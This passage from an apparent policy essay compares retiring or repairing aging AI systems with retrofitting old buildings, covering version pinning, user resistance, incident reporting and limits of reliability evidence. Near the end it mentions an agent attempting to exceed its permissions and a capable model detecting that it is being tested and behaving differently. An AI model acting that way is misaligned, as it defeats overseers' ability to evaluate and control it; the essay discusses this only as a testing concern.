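That is less than the repair costs. If the model would stay for two more years, the repair would prevent 18 months of losses, or $225,000. The repair becomes worthwhile when the model has more than about 12 months left:

6 + $80,000 / $12,500 = 12.4

Almost any owner can say a system is due for replacement next year. A 2001 EU directive made this kind of promise binding for power stations. The owner of an old plant could avoid new emission limits by agreeing to run it for no more than 20,000 hours from 2008 and to close it by the end of 2015. An AI law could similarly let an owner choose retirement instead of repair, with a final date, a maximum number of uses and basic limits on the system until then. Without the maximum, the owner could put every new case through the old system before it closed.

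Quick replacement is less common than the release dates suggest. Business customers of a hosted model can often "pin" a version, meaning they keep using one dated release until the provider withdraws it. Pinning has safety advantages, because the record of failure-free use continues and nobody has to repeat the tests, but it also preserves the version's known faults. When the provider withdraws the version, the customer may not have enough time to test the next one. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, or about 43 working days. The benefits office would process about 12,900 applications in that time. If nothing went wrong, that would be enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 4,300, but not 1 in 10,000, which takes 100 working days.

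The code around a model usually stays in use after the model is retired. DoorDash's six-month estimate was for a model inside a larger system, and the models the company could drop quickly presumably had fewer connections. Retiring the office's language model would leave behind the prompts, scripts and nightly copies of the scores, along with any faults they contain. Retiring a model can therefore replace the technical work on that model, but seldom the work on the whole pipeline.

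Users may also resist changes to a system. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users complained that they had lost a model whose manner they liked or that they had built their work around. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and withdrew it from ChatGPT permanently in February 2026. Some of this resistance is reasonable, because what people have learned about when to trust a system may no longer apply after a change. Ferrario and Hatherley discuss "update compatibility", which means limiting how far a new version's behaviour departs from the old one's where users depend on it. They would also tell users only about changes that matter to their work, because users would soon stop reading notices if they received one for every update.

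Downloaded weights have no retirement date, so a hospital could still be running a 2024 model in 2040 without anyone outside the hospital knowing.

### Faster feedback

Los Angeles waited 13 years for an earthquake to test its 1981 ordinance properly, and San Francisco's cheaper bolts-plus option still has not had such a test. The owner of an AI system can collect evidence every day of whether a change works. For example, the benefits office could process half of its applications with a new document reader and half with the old one, then see within weeks which made fewer mistakes. A city could hardly run the same trial on its buildings, because it would have to leave half of them unstrengthened until an earthquake came.

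This helps the standard more than it helps any other part of a mandate. A regulator can start with a rough requirement, look at the failures that follow and revise it, without leaving people exposed for a decade. It also helps that many offices can use copies of the same system. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million takes 3 million applications without a failure, which one office would need 40 years to process. If 400 offices of the same size used the same system, they would process 30 million applications a year between them and reach 3 million in about 25 working days.

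To find faults by comparing results, offices that screen applicants with an AI system would have to run the same version on similar applicants, and somebody would have to collect the results. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, so that a fault found in one city can lead to a correction in all of them. Most AI systems have no equivalent reporting requirement, and a wrongly refused application is harder to notice than a collapsed wall.

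Daily experience teaches the least about failures that are both rare and severe. The LessWrong essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* explains why by describing how engineers build things that have to work the first time. They know exactly what the device must do and the conditions it will face. They also have a detailed model of how it works, and they check the model's predictions against measurements from many kinds of tests. An instrument for a spacecraft that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere worked on its first visit, although nobody could rehearse the flight.

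AI developers lack that kind of understanding, so they can't be confident that a good record will continue in new conditions. In the comments below the essay, its author gives the example of a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and then has to drive fast in cold rain. The essay is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for example, found and run a company by itself. The most serious failures of such a system might leave no chance to correct it and try again.

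One reader replied that engineers could still make AI highly reliable at narrow tasks, just as car engineering is useful without solving every problem that traffic causes. This reply is persuasive for the benefits pipeline, because the task is fairly narrow, the office can list the conditions that have changed, and it can correct most mistakes later. The essay has the better argument when an agent acts with wide permissions in situations nobody has tested. A regulator should not accept millions of uneventful uses as proof that such an agent is safe.

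Earthquake engineers also face rare, severe events, and they run tests rather than wait for them. They shook full-size wall sections in laboratories before writing the special procedure for brick buildings. The closest AI equivalents are simulated attacks, planted errors and the study of near misses, such as an agent's failed attempt to exceed its permissions. These tests are less trustworthy than shaking-table tests because a capable model, unlike a brick wall, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

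### Problems that buildings and AI systems share

Some of the hardest problems with regulating old buildings also apply to AI systems. For example, regulators still have to find the systems. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the provider of an AI agent should begin with a complete inventory of what the agent does to the outside world, where its data goes, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. This comes before classifying the agent, because the law can impose different duties for two agents with the same design if one answers customers' questions and the other ranks job applicants. Use also affects how urgently buildings must be retrofitted. Los Angeles gave a crowded hall less time to comply than a small shop.

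The person who pays for a repair is still often not the person it protects. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Smalley, expects companies and utilities to keep ignoring security to save money upfront. A recall makes the manufacturer pay, but this is difficult with open-weight models. A developer that gives a model away has no contract with most of its users and earns nothing from them, so it has little reason to repair an old version. That may leave only the deployer to pay for the repair.

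Owners can also be slow when the repair is free and takes minutes. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack spread through computers that still lacked it and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Some trusts could have installed the patch but had not. Others had scanners and similar equipment that ran on old versions of Windows, which staff could not safely update without the manufacturer. A deadline for hospitals would have helped with the first group, but the second would also have required a legal duty on the manufacturers.
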